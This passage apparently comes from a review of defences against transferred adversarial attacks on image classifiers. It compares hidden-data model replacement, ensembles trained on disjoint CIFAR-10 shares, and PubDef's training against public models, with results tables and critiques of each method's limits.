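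Other attackers tried to avoid fitting the leaked versions too closely. One moved examples away from the point where the attack worked best. Fewer than 36% of these examples transferred, and 37% of those that did passed the filter. Two attacks designed to transfer well lowered the number of leaks the defence could withstand by 0.5 to 1.0.

A better-equipped imitator, with enough data for the task, could train dozens of versions from scratch, each with its own hidden data, and attack them all together. Seven leaked versions were enough to raise the success rate to 75% against the carefully chosen hidden data, and this imitator would not have to wait for leaks. The imitator's versions would lack the owner's exact training images, which might reduce transfer. Ding and colleagues report no tests against any kind of imitator.

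Neither paper tests a model trained with hidden data against attacks made using an ordinary surrogate trained on separately collected images. The results therefore show how to make a replacement differ from a stolen model, but not whether hidden data protects a model from an outsider who has stolen nothing.

### Ensembles whose members train on different data

A defender can run different models together and average their answers instead of deploying them one after another. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, divided CIFAR-10 among three, five or seven models so that no two shared an image. They tuned each model's training settings, such as the learning rate, on its own share of the data. They compared these ensembles with ordinary ones, in which every model trained on the full dataset.

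The attacker crafted examples on several surrogates at once with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of images on which the attack left the ensemble's prediction unchanged, averaged over three related attacks.

| Models in the ensemble | Shared data: accuracy | Shared data: prediction unchanged | Separate data: accuracy | Separate data: prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
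| 3 | 88% | 31% | 87% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 35% | 84% | 70% |
| 7 | 94% | 37% | 81% | 74% |

The gain in robustness is large, but accuracy also falls sharply with seven models, each trained on only a seventh of the images. The paper uses "robust accuracy" to mean the share of predictions that the attack did not change. This includes images that the ensemble misclassified both before and after the attack, so the share it still classified correctly must be lower.

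Andreina and colleagues credit separate tuning for most of the gain. In their regression, they attribute 34.5 percentage points to it and another 2.9 to each additional model, and they find no significant effect from varying the architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule. But the models had separate data in every separately tuned ensemble and in no ordinary one, so the regression can't separate the effect of tuning from that of data. That would require tuning the models separately on the same images.

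They also compared an even division of the classes with an uneven one and found almost no difference in robustness. Models with separate images therefore gain little from also having different class proportions, though the comparison doesn't measure what the separate images contribute. On Fashion-MNIST, separate tuning had no significant effect, but the ordinary ensembles already kept about 94% of their predictions, which left little room for improvement.

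An attacker might also assemble a similar ensemble. *RobustBlack* (2024) warns that ensembles that do well in standard white-box tests may be less effective against transferred attacks, especially if the attacker's surrogates resemble the ensemble's members.

### Training directly against public models

Many attackers will download a public model as a surrogate, so *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2024) adds attacks from public models to the training data. The method resembles the data-centric approach of adding adversarial examples before training, but it chooses its source models for variety.

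For CIFAR-10, the defender picks four public models. One had ordinary training, two had adversarial training (one with an L-infinity budget and one with an L2 budget), and the fourth was trained to handle corrupted images, such as blurred ones. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, PubDef uses three models, leaving out the L2 one. The defender crafts adversarial examples on each model with projected gradient descent, then trains the target model on these and the original images, all with correct labels.

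Sitawarin and colleagues tested the result against 11 attack methods on 24 public models, which makes 264 combinations. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under the strongest of those attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: strongest attack | CIFAR-100: no attack | CIFAR-100: strongest attack | ImageNet: no attack | ImageNet: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
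| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was more accurate and harder to fool than adversarial training on all three datasets. It also remained accurate against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the strongest attack that combined a new source model with a new method. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

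The variety of the source models mattered more than their number. Training against all 24 public models gained only about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the model trained on corrupted images lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.6% to 56.9%, while leaving out the ordinary model lowered it only to 83.4%.

In one comparison, Sitawarin and colleagues adapted *TRS* to train a single target whose gradients would differ from those of fixed public models. This target kept 49.9% accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, far better than ordinary training but far worse than PubDef. It was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 86.1%. Some of its protection may have come from smoothness, which *TRS* also encourages. For a defender who knows which public models attackers are likely to use, training on attacks made with those models worked much better than training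 to differ from them.

PubDef needs to be combined with other defences. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, and an attack using 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise raised accuracy under the query attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%.

The tests also assume that attackers can't train or fine-tune a surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect data, train a private surrogate and perhaps get past the defence. That attacker could also run PubDef on their own images. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found that defended surrogates usually produce stronger attacks on defended targets, with exceptions for a few attack methods. The data-centric method's accuracy under attack fell by more than half once the attacker had its training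 data and objective, and nobody has reported the same test for PubDef.
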